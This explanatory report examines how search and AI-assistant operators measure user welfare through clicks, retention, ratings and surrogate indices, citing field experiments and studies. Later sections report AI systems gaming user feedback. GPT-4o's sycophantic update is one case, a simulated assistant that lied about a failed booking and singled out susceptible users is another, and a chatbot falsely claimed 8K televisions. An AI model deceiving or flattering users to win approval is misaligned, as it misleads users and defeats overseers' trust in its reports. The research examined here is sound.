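The number of users can't show which version of a search engine is better in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. A better version should increase sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often, and reduce queries per session, as long as people still complete their tasks.

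Suppose people normally visit ten times a month and search twice per visit, which makes 20 queries. After a bug, they visit 9.95 times and search 2.21 times per visit, which makes 22. The total rises by 10%, although people are visiting slightly less often and working harder each time. Google's delay experiments counted daily searches per user, which also combines visit frequency with searches per visit.

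The condition about completing the task is hard to check. Kohavi and colleagues warn that fewer queries per session may mean that people gave up. People may also stop because they accept a wrong answer, as many did after a single query about the 4Runner in the car experiment. A router that minimised queries per session would have favoured that wrong answer.

Sessions per user can also fall because search is serving users better. If a shopper needs three visits to compare two vans from a page of links, but only one with a good generated comparison, the better route produces two fewer sessions. Counting tasks instead of sessions would fix this, and Kohavi and colleagues would prefer to do so, but they had no good way to identify tasks. The van comparison might span several sessions, one of which might also include a search for cinema times.

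Reformulations are somewhat easier to interpret. *What Matters in a Measure* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that combined search logs with software that recognised facial expressions. People tended to show expressions of anger during queries they went on to rephrase, and expressions of happiness during long visits to a clicked page. This supports treating a reformulation as a sign of trouble on average. But someone who moves from "best small van" to "small van load space seats folded" may have learnt from the first results which feature matters to her.

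### Purchases

Purchases are the obvious measure for a shopping site. A purchase looks like stronger evidence than a click because the buyer spends money, and it is closer to the decision the router is supposed to improve.

Doug Turnbull, a search engineer who used to work at the e-commerce company Shopify, explains in a blog post why the total value of sales, Shopify's standard measure, works badly in practice. Checkouts are rare, and one very large purchase can ruin a comparison between two groups of shoppers. If 10,000 shoppers in each group spend $5 on average, each group spends $50,000, so one customer who buys a $50,000 Rolex doubles their group's total. Turnbull recommends measuring events close to the search, such as clicks and items that people add to their basket from the results, and separately studying how these relate to sales and retention.

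This advice deals with noise, but it doesn't make a sale a good measure of the buyer's welfare. If a summary leaves out the cost of insurance and the shopper leases the wrong van, the system still records a success. Cancellations and returns would reveal some of these mistakes, but only for products that people can send back. An evening out can't be returned, so Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, subtract travel time and cost from the enjoyment of a recommended activity. By that measure, someone who accepts a recommendation for a well-reviewed restaurant across town can end up worse off than if she had gone to a nearby café.

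Advertising revenue is further from the user's interests. Thomas and colleagues, writing from experience at Bing, call income "a loose proxy at best" for value. A later Bing experiment changed how advert titles looked and raised revenue by 12%, which set off an automatic alert for suspiciously high revenue, but this time there was no bug. Kohavi's book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* reports that repeated tests confirmed the increase, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Experimenters could not have distinguished this change from the earlier bug by revenue alone.

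### A user with two selves

Time spent would be an ambiguous signal of welfare even if an operator could measure it perfectly. A guest at a party may empty a bowl of crisps and wish that the host hadn't refilled it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model this conflict mathematically. They give the user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and define her welfare as the benefit to the reflective self. In the model, the platform's operator wants to make her happy but can observe only how much she consumes.

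She views items such as videos or posts one after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to her reflective self, for as long as that self wants more;
- W is what she could get from spending the same time elsewhere;
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that her reflective self still wants more;
- p, the moreishness, is the chance that an item makes her impulsive self go straight on to the next one.

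While her reflective self wants more, she gains v̄ − W per item. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, so with a q of 0.8 it lasts five. After that she gets nothing from further items, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her impulsive self. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W, the value of the time. Adding the phases gives:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

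expected welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

Moreishness therefore increases consumption and reduces welfare. If the user's expected welfare is negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows the results for v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness | Items viewed | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

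An operator who tests increasingly moreish content will see consumption rise until the user abruptly quits. In this example, consumption peaks at 15 items, the point at which her welfare reaches zero.

Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If the content has no moreishness but its span rises from 0.8 to 0.9, she views ten items and her welfare doubles from 10 to 20. If the span stays at 0.8 and moreishness rises to five sixths, she also views ten items, but her welfare falls to 5. An operator who sees only the average session length can't tell these cases apart.

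### Which features of the content decide it

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises consumption differs from the content that maximises welfare, the consumption-maximising content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

The second reason applies even to users without an impulsive self. Suppose a user could watch five good instructional videos with a value of 3 each, for a total welfare of 10. The platform instead shows her a drawn-out series with a span of 0.9 and a value of 1.5 per video, so she watches ten videos and her welfare is 5. This case probably matters more for search than moreishness does. Few people compulsively look up facts such as van heights, but an AI assistant could spread a comparison over five exchanges when one answer would have been enough.

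Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content may also be more valuable. If value per item rises steadily from 3 to 4 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1, and the other numbers stay the same, welfare is highest at a moreishness of about 0.55.

Maximising consumption is fairly safe if no item is very moreish and all items have similar value. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.1, every item's value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best session for the user has five items on average. The theorem then guarantees that the user loses at most about 1.3 of a possible welfare of around 10. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

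A longer list of suggestions is more likely to hook the user's impulsive self, but also more likely to help her find something she values. If each item has a 10% chance of hooking the impulsive self, three items have a 27% chance of doing so and ten have a 65% chance. In the extended model, the number of suggestions that maximises consumption tends to be higher than the number that is best for her, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct an exception.

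One suggestion is that platforms track both how many people visit and how long they stay to find out what kind of content they have. In one example, a user with W = 1 and a busier user with W = 2 both visit when moreishness is 0.5, and each views six items. When moreishness rises to 0.8, the busier user stops visiting and the other views nine items. The average session grows by half, but total consumption falls from 12 items to 9. Platforms can also add a suggested break, since people who leave as soon as they reach one were probably staying on impulse.

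The model is theoretical and includes no data on how moreish any real product is. It assumes that users correctly predict how much they will get from a visit, and it leaves out habits. It also defines welfare by what the reflective self prefers, and someone who enjoys an aimless evening of videos might object.

### Engagement and interest on Facebook Reels

Meta has compared behaviour with what people say about the same videos. In January 2026 it described random surveys on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, that ask viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. When Meta's previous rules for inferring interests classed a video as a true interest, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The rules identified only 45.4% of the videos that did match viewers' interests. A model trained on the survey answers raised these figures to 63.2% and 66.1%.

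Meta then used the model's predictions in its ranking. Meta reports that in tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The new model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviour, along with some new features. Part of its improvement over the old rules may have come from learning from the surveys how to weigh the same signals, so the old rules' low precision doesn't show that behaviour contains little information about interests. The live test also suggests that, for these videos, the goals of matching people's stated interests and increasing engagement were roughly aligned.

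The survey measures interest, which is still an imperfect proxy for welfare. The shopper who meant to compare delivery vans but watched sports cars instead could truthfully answer that every video matched her interests.

### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering for at least two minutes.

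Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Effects are reported in standard deviations (SD) of the answers about the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |
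| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. But people said they only slightly preferred the engagement ranking's selection overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological ranking. The direction of the error therefore depends on the type of content. A single average would not have shown this, just as average approval may not show which requests benefit from a search.

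Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly 20. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Giving people what they ask for may therefore make them more comfortable without making them better informed.

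The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Rating 20 tweets one by one also encourages more reflection than scrolling does. This helps to measure reflective preferences, but people may not have those preferences so clearly in mind during ordinary use. The simulated feed drew on only 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a real feed could turn out quite differently.

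### The case for retention

Retention avoids some of these problems. A feed that is hard to stop scrolling can keep someone for an extra hour tonight, but she decides again tomorrow whether to open it, and by then she may regret the hour. In the two-selves model, the reflective self makes that decision.

Whether a user returns can also reflect consequences that no signal from the original session could capture. If a summary leads the shopper to the wrong van, she may go elsewhere for her next big decision once she finds out. Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of the criterion Bing uses to judge experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

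This argument requires people to notice how good the service is, connect it with what happened later, know roughly what the alternatives offer, and act on what they know. Otherwise they may keep using a service that has become worse. Even if they do all this, a return shows only that a visit seems better than the alternative. For example, the user in the table above keeps coming back while her welfare falls from 10 to 1.

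The number of daily users is a cruder version of the same signal. A reported fall in that number preceded OpenAI's removal of its router for free users. Thomas and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a restaurant, whose owners can count repeat visits and trust that these have something to do with the food, even though repeat visits are not a direct measure of its quality.

### Paying people to change search engines

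Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested several of these assumptions in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users. At the start, 96% of them did most of their searching on Google. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used over the next two months.

One group had to choose a default search engine and got step-by-step help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Bing. On its own, this is good evidence for retention as a measure of user welfare, since people stayed with Google even when switching took almost no effort.

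Another group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. Among Google users offered $10, 58% switched. After the two weeks, they had to choose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. Of the people who actively chose to stay with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Many people had therefore stayed with Google partly because they had a low opinion of Bing, which they had hardly tried. Habit may also explain some of the change.

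Another group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users agreed. Nobody reminded them to change back. Two weeks later, 60% of those who had switched were still using Bing, and after two months 46% were. When asked why, 38% of those who stayed said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy. If those answers apply to everyone who stayed, about one in five of the people who took the $10 were still using Bing after two months out of inertia, and Bing's records would show them as retained users.

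The experiment also tested directly whether worse results drive people away. For some of the Google users in the group with the two-week offer, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These users noticed the difference, rating Bing's relevance and overall quality significantly lower. But Bing's share of users in this group fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as nine points. Allcott and colleagues also cite the court in the American antitrust case against Google, which said the company's internal experiments suggested that a large drop in quality would not cost it much revenue.

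They also used the data to build a model of the market, and estimated that 34% of users are persistently inattentive to their choice of search engine. The model predicts that if Bing were the default in every browser, its share would rise by 39 percentage points, but consumers would be worse off by an average of $73 a year because many would stay with Bing despite strongly preferring Google.

Retention still has some value as a signal, since most people did prefer Google and those who tried Bing revised their opinions in response to its quality. The experiment measured only the choice between two established search engines on desktop computers, and its participants were more educated and had higher incomes than the average American. People may behave differently with a new AI assistant, where habits are weaker, or on phones, where Allcott and colleagues suggest switching may take more effort.

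### How little return visits respond

Retention also changes so little that an operator can rarely learn from it. In slides titled *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, Kohavi says the typical effect of Bing's experiments on sessions per user is close to zero. Based on thousands of experiments, he treats the effects as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25%. An apparent improvement of 2% would be eight standard deviations from the average, so he would first look for a mistake.

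An experiment would need about 2.6 million people in each group to reliably detect a 0.25% change in sessions per user, if the standard deviation is as large as the average. A change of 0.1% would take 16 million. Running the test for longer may not help, because Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error didn't shrink with time for several of Bing's key measures. A router that improves one answer in 50 could easily help people without a detectable change in how often they return.

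Researchers at Meta had the same difficulty when they tried to predict return visits directly. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked separate samples of viewers one of three questions about a video: whether it had been worth their time, how well it matched their interests, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each sample had more than 58,000 responses.

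A model using only past behaviour correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day 78.0% of the time. Adding the person's answer about returning raised this to 83.0%. Adding the answer about whether the video was worth watching left it at 78.0%. Adding the answer about interests raised it to 78.2%, an increase that could be chance.

People's judgement of whether a video was worth their time didn't help to predict whether they came back, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer satisfaction from return visits. But they were judging one video among many, and the past behaviour in the model may already have reflected their general satisfaction. The question about returning names the platform, so the answers may partly measure habit.

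When the platform used predicted answers to that question in its ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Negative feedback fell by about 1.5%, roughly 50 times as much, so it was a much more sensitive measure of the ranking change than sessions per user. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish an effect on longer-term value to users.

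### What Netflix claims for its recommendations

Retention should be more informative when people pay, because a subscriber who stays may have decided that the service is worth another month's fee, though some stay only because they haven't got round to cancelling. Netflix could therefore argue more plausibly than most platforms that engagement and retention reflect what users want.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, model the viewing of two million American subscribers to estimate the effect of Netflix's recommendations. They estimate that replacing the current system with an older kind of personalised algorithm would reduce engagement by 4%. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%, and recommending titles at random by 16%.

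Zielnicki and colleagues present engagement and variety of viewing as strong proxies for the value of recommendations to the firm, because both correlate with long-term satisfaction and retention. They expect higher retention to reflect some gain for customers too, but make no precise claims about the value to users. Their model represents a recommendation as a bonus that makes a title more likely to be chosen, without determining why. The same extra viewing would appear in the data whether a recommendation saved someone 20 minutes of looking for a film she will love or showed her a film she wouldn't have minded missing.

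## Ratings, votes and reported satisfaction

People know what they wanted from a search, so an operator can ask them whether they were satisfied instead of inferring it from clicks, viewing time or return visits. Operators collect this explicit feedback in four common ways.

| Feedback | Who gives it | When | What the person can know by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs up or down | Users who choose to press a button | Usually just after a response | Whether the answer reads well and fits what she already knew |
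| Side-by-side vote | Users who see two answers and choose to vote | After reading some or all of both | How the answers differ, but often not which is right |
| Survey | People who agree to answer questions | After a task, or days later | How the search went, and perhaps how the choice turned out |
| Reactions in the conversation | Users who type one | In the next message or a later one | Whatever has come to light by then |

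A system that uses reactions in a conversation needs a classifier to label messages such as "thanks, that's what I needed" or "no, I meant with the seats folded". These reactions also come from people who never press a rating button. But a shopper who believes a wrong figure for a car's load space may type the same thanks as one who has the right figure.

Users give most of this feedback within minutes, but the shopper may not discover a van's real load space until she tries to fill it. Any rating she gives before then measures how good the answer seems, as the ratings did in the car experiment.

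Side-by-side votes are more useful for routing than thumbs-up ratings when the two answers come from different routes. The vote compares both answers to the same request, so it measures the gain the user perceives from one route over the other, while a thumbs-up rates only one route's answer.

### Who answers

Suppose half of all users vote, and 60% of the votes favour route A. If all the non-voters preferred the other route, A's true support would be 30%. If they all preferred A, it would be 80%. If only one user in 100 votes, the range is 0.6% to 99.6%. More traffic doesn't narrow that range, so the operator has to assume that voters resemble everyone else.

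Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how users' choices about which responses to rate skewed feedback on Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, then rated the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. A search-decision router trained on the same kind of data could stop asking a shopper how many parcels she carries, because all the credit would go to the answer that her reply made possible.

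Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to reward flattery. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict a rating from the type of conversation alone. Nie and colleagues concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only to help choose training examples. They don't report how large each bias was, and social chat is very different from search, but an operator could check for the same patterns in search ratings.

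Surveying a random sample of users, as Meta does on Reels, is better than waiting for volunteers. The operator can then compare the past behaviour of people who answer with that of people who decline. A random sample still misses anyone who disliked the product enough to leave before the survey.

### Votes for citations in Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on AI answers that draw on web search. From March 18 to May 8, 2025, visitors to a public website typed their own questions and saw answers from two anonymous models side by side. They could vote at any point for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The published data contain 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about half of the conversations received a vote, and people who visit a site for comparing AI models may not resemble ordinary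 searchers.

The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score s and can include features of the answers, such as their length x:

log [ P(A wins) / P(B wins) ] = s_A − s_B + β(x_A − x_B)

A positive β means the answer with more of the feature tends to win. The researchers normalised the differences in each feature. The last column shows how a one-unit normalised difference would affect an answer that otherwise had a 50% chance of winning.

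| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims to which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 | 57% |
| Claims that the cited page contradicts | Not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an increase in voter support as relevant ones. People seldom open the sources cited in an AI Overview, and if these voters behaved similarly, most of them couldn't have known which citations were irrelevant. The analysis found no such effect for contradictions, but this doesn't show that voters noticed them, because contradictions are probably rare and the analysis covered only about 800 conversations.

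A router rewarded for votes might learn to fetch many passages and cite them all, whether or not they helped. But Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have covered more of the question, and voters may have liked them for that reason. An experiment that added irrelevant citations at random to otherwise identical answers would show whether the citations themselves attract votes.

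Accuracy can't explain much of the difference in win rates between models. One of Perplexity's models won 67% of its comparisons and one of OpenAI's won 35%, although they correctly answered 92% and 89% of a sample of 500 factual questions. Those questions are a narrow test, since only about a fifth of the prompts in Search Arena asked for a simple fact. Voters could have been responding to real differences in analysis or advice.

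The votes weren't random, either. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It isn't clear who was right when they disagreed, since an expert may know more about the subject but can't be sure what the user meant by the question.

### Voting on whether to search

The same project also compared two routes directly by having visitors to a companion site for general chat compare Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. The researchers hid the inline citations to keep them from swaying the votes.

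Voters showed almost no overall preference, with 143 votes for the answer that used search, 156 for the one that didn't, and 245 ties. But they preferred search when the prompt asked for a fact (p = 0.012). For tasks such as translating or rewriting text, they leaned towards the answer without search, though that could be chance (p = 0.077). Breaking the votes down by type of request required no answer key, and it suggests a simple routing rule that an operator would miss by looking only at the totals.

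On the search site, the version of Gemini without search lost to models with search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. This is weaker evidence about the value of searching, because Gemini's opponents included other companies' models and could show citations.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

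OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which score responses for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that ratings can favour agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift.

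It is unclear how much of the shift came from ratings. The update also changed how ChatGPT used more recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before the update's release generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also tried the new model with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial had responded well.

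So OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, then relied on their approval to decide whether the training had worked. A second measure of approval is unlikely to reveal a fault that people like. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025, copied on its user forum), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since said it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even if the trial with users goes well.

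It kept ratings, and noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, and it suggests that an operator could investigate the answers people rate down without rewarding the system for every answer they rate up.

### Learning whom to mislead

OpenAI's update changed the model's behaviour for users in general. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings could also produce harm aimed at a few people. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the responses. The researchers trained the first model on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

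In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to encourage harmful choices and to agree with extreme political views.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations susceptible, meaning they would reward the assistant for endorsing something harmful. The assistant learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and to behave badly only with them. Average ratings would hardly reveal this. If the harmful answers raised approval among the 2% from 50% to 100% and nothing else changed, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which an operator might see as a small improvement.

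Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. With this filtering, the assistant in the booking task stopped lying about the booking but started discouraging the user from travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

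No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The models are also old, and the largest has only 27 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a replication with a 2026 model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that the general problem remains, since it says most methods of training models against manipulative outputs have mixed success or require cumbersome evaluations. For example, rewarding a model for true statements can lead it to deceive in ways that are harder to detect.

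A router has less opportunity for this than a chatbot, because it chooses a route and doesn't write the reply. But if it used a person's history as an input, it could learn that some people give a thumbs-up to any quick, confident answer, and stop running searches for them, though they would be the least likely to notice.

### What real users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide the closest evidence from real users. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it might distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements with its own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

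In a separate set of conversations that users submitted with feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had above-average rates of thumbs-up. The harmful element may not explain the higher rates, because people may press the button more often in personal conversations, where these risks are also more common. The researchers also measured potential rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards.

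A user's later messages can correct an early rating, but only if the user returns and mentions what happened. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted for them, then came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". If they had given the original draft a thumbs-up, it would still be recorded as a success.

### Rating after the outcome

An operator could also wait to ask until the user knows more. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated this with a shopping chatbot that could see the prices and features of three products. A language model played a customer who had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the chatbot for information. The customer bought one product or none, and the researchers scored the decision:

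- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement;
- for a product that did, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

A customer who paid $625 when a suitable television cost $500 would score 0.8. This comes close to measuring user decision quality.

When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

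The researchers then had the customer learn something about the outcome before rating, such as whether the product met the requirement. With this training, satisfaction and decision scores rose, and the average score ended above zero. In the television example, the chatbot correctly replied that none of the options had 8K resolution. Simulations of restaurant and course advice gave similar results, and the researchers report that the method also improved decisions and satisfaction in a study with human participants.

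An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot no longer gained by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that even a somewhat inaccurate simulation can remove this incentive. But a simulation would reveal that a van's boot opening is too narrow only if it included the shopper's actual parcels, and a system that knew her needs that well could have given her better advice to begin with.

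Asking her three months into the lease avoids the need for a simulation, because by then she knows whether the parcels fit. She still doesn't know how the other van would have worked out, so she can rate her choice but can't tell what, if anything, she lost by making it. She may also credit the search system for something the dealer told her, and fewer people will answer that late.

A more specific question can catch some mistakes without the wait. If the system asks which load space figure she used in her comparison, it can check her reply against the manufacturer's figure for folded seats. A general question such as "How satisfied were you?" would miss this error. This approach works only where the operator knows which fact matters and has a reliable figure for it.

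### What a survey of 30 people can settle

Even a well-designed survey needs enough participants. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva et al., 2026), 30 social scientists and social science students searched for publications and datasets with and without an AI summary of the top five results. Each did one ten-minute task with each version, in varying order, and answered questions on 1-to-7 scales after each task.

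| | Without summary | With summary | 95% interval for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the search | 4.90 | 5.37 | −0.19 to 1.12 |
| Confidence in deciding which results to explore | 5.13 | 5.43 | −0.41 to 1.01 |

Both differences favour the summaries, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.484 and 0.787, corrected for multiple tests). The intervals include a slight fall in satisfaction and a rise of more than a point, so the study shows neither that summaries help nor that they make no difference. Fifteen people preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and seven had no preference.

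If the true effects were as large as the observed ones, a study of this design would need about 110 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in satisfaction, and about 315 for the difference in confidence, even without the correction. Schott and colleagues say they chose the sample to find directions and gather comments, and 30 people may be enough for that.

The confidence question comes close to measuring what a router should improve, because it is about a decision the user had just made. But the researchers didn't grade the sources people chose, so a larger sample would show only whether summaries made people more confident in their choices. In a separate check, three of the researchers rated only five of ten summaries from the same model as fully correct.

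## Combining signals and checking them against outcomes

An operator can combine several signals to estimate an outcome that it can't observe in time, and can check that estimate on requests whose outcomes become known. Every method relies on an assumption, and most of these assumptions are hard to check without seeing the hidden outcome.

### Predicting a late outcome from early signals

Suppose a company asks shoppers three months after a search whether they are still happy with what they chose, but doesn't want to wait that long to judge each change to its results page. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) propose predicting the late outcome from several early signals. The company fits a model to data from past users, for whom it has both the signals and the outcome. It then runs a short experiment and compares the average prediction, called the surrogate index,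 between people who saw the new page and those who saw the old one.

In the simplest version, the company multiplies the change in each signal by that signal's weight in the past data. Say that shoppers who opened a source were 4 percentage points more likely to be happy later, and those who rephrased their query were 10 points less likely. A new summary lowers the share who open a source by 20 points and the share who rephrase by 15. The predicted effect is:

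(−0.20 × 4) + (−0.15 × −10) = +0.7 points

This is right only if three assumptions hold. The company must have assigned the pages randomly, or as good as randomly. The link between the signals and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the past data (comparability). And the whole effect of the change must pass through the early signals (surrogacy), so that once we know a user's signals, also knowing which page she saw doesn't help us predict how happy she will be.

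Surrogacy is the hardest to satisfy. The summary might reduce rephrasing partly because people accept a wrong load-space figure. If that figure leads 2% of shoppers to choose a van they later regret, and neither signal reflects this, the true effect is a loss of 1.3 points. The company can't detect this from its two datasets, because the past data don't include the new page and the experiment doesn't include the late outcome.

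Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advert. Clicks predict purchases in data from informative adverts, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error. In general, more signals make surrogacy more plausible but don't guarantee it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index can fail even when the signals carry the whole effect. For example, a change might greatly increase engagement among loyal users, who would have stayed anyway, and slightly reduce it among those close to leaving. Overall engagement then rises while retention falls, which is a case of the surrogate paradox.

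The method has done well in some real tests. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California, setting aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learning to predict them from three other sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they got estimates close to the programme's actual effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. But they knew the nine-year results when they concluded that six quarters were enough. Someone evaluating a new programme would have to assume that, so Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have worked before.

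Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the method on 200 experiments with Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days, and report that the predicted and actual averages led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. The paper's other figures imply that agreement was at most 92.5%, and always predicting "no significant effect" would have given about 79%. The results for launches are more informative. The index identified 65% of the changes that the 63-day data supported launching, and 79% of the changes it recommended were supported by that data. None of the recommended changes was significantly harmful in the 63-day data. The test was fairly easy, since the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it, which make up 22% of the period.

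*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is closer to routing because it involved choosing a treatment for each customer. A policy trained on an index of 18-month revenue beat the company's existing practice, while one trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement over that practice. In both studies, the outcome was something the company wanted. An index trained to predict revenue or retention can at best predict that outcome, which is not the same as user welfare.

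### Learning from past experiments

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. They also found that the short-term version of the target measure is often hard to improve on, so an elaborate index may add little.

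The exceptions matter for routers because they include changes to the quality or relevance of content. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed a comparison group's. Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality filters were more active after one month but less active after two years. Switching between a summary and a page of links also changes the quality of what people read, so a router's operator has less reason than most to trust a two-week result.

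A company that has run many experiments can use them to choose its proxies. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term goal:

quality = corr(Δ_N, Δ_P) / √(1 + noise / Var(Δ_P))

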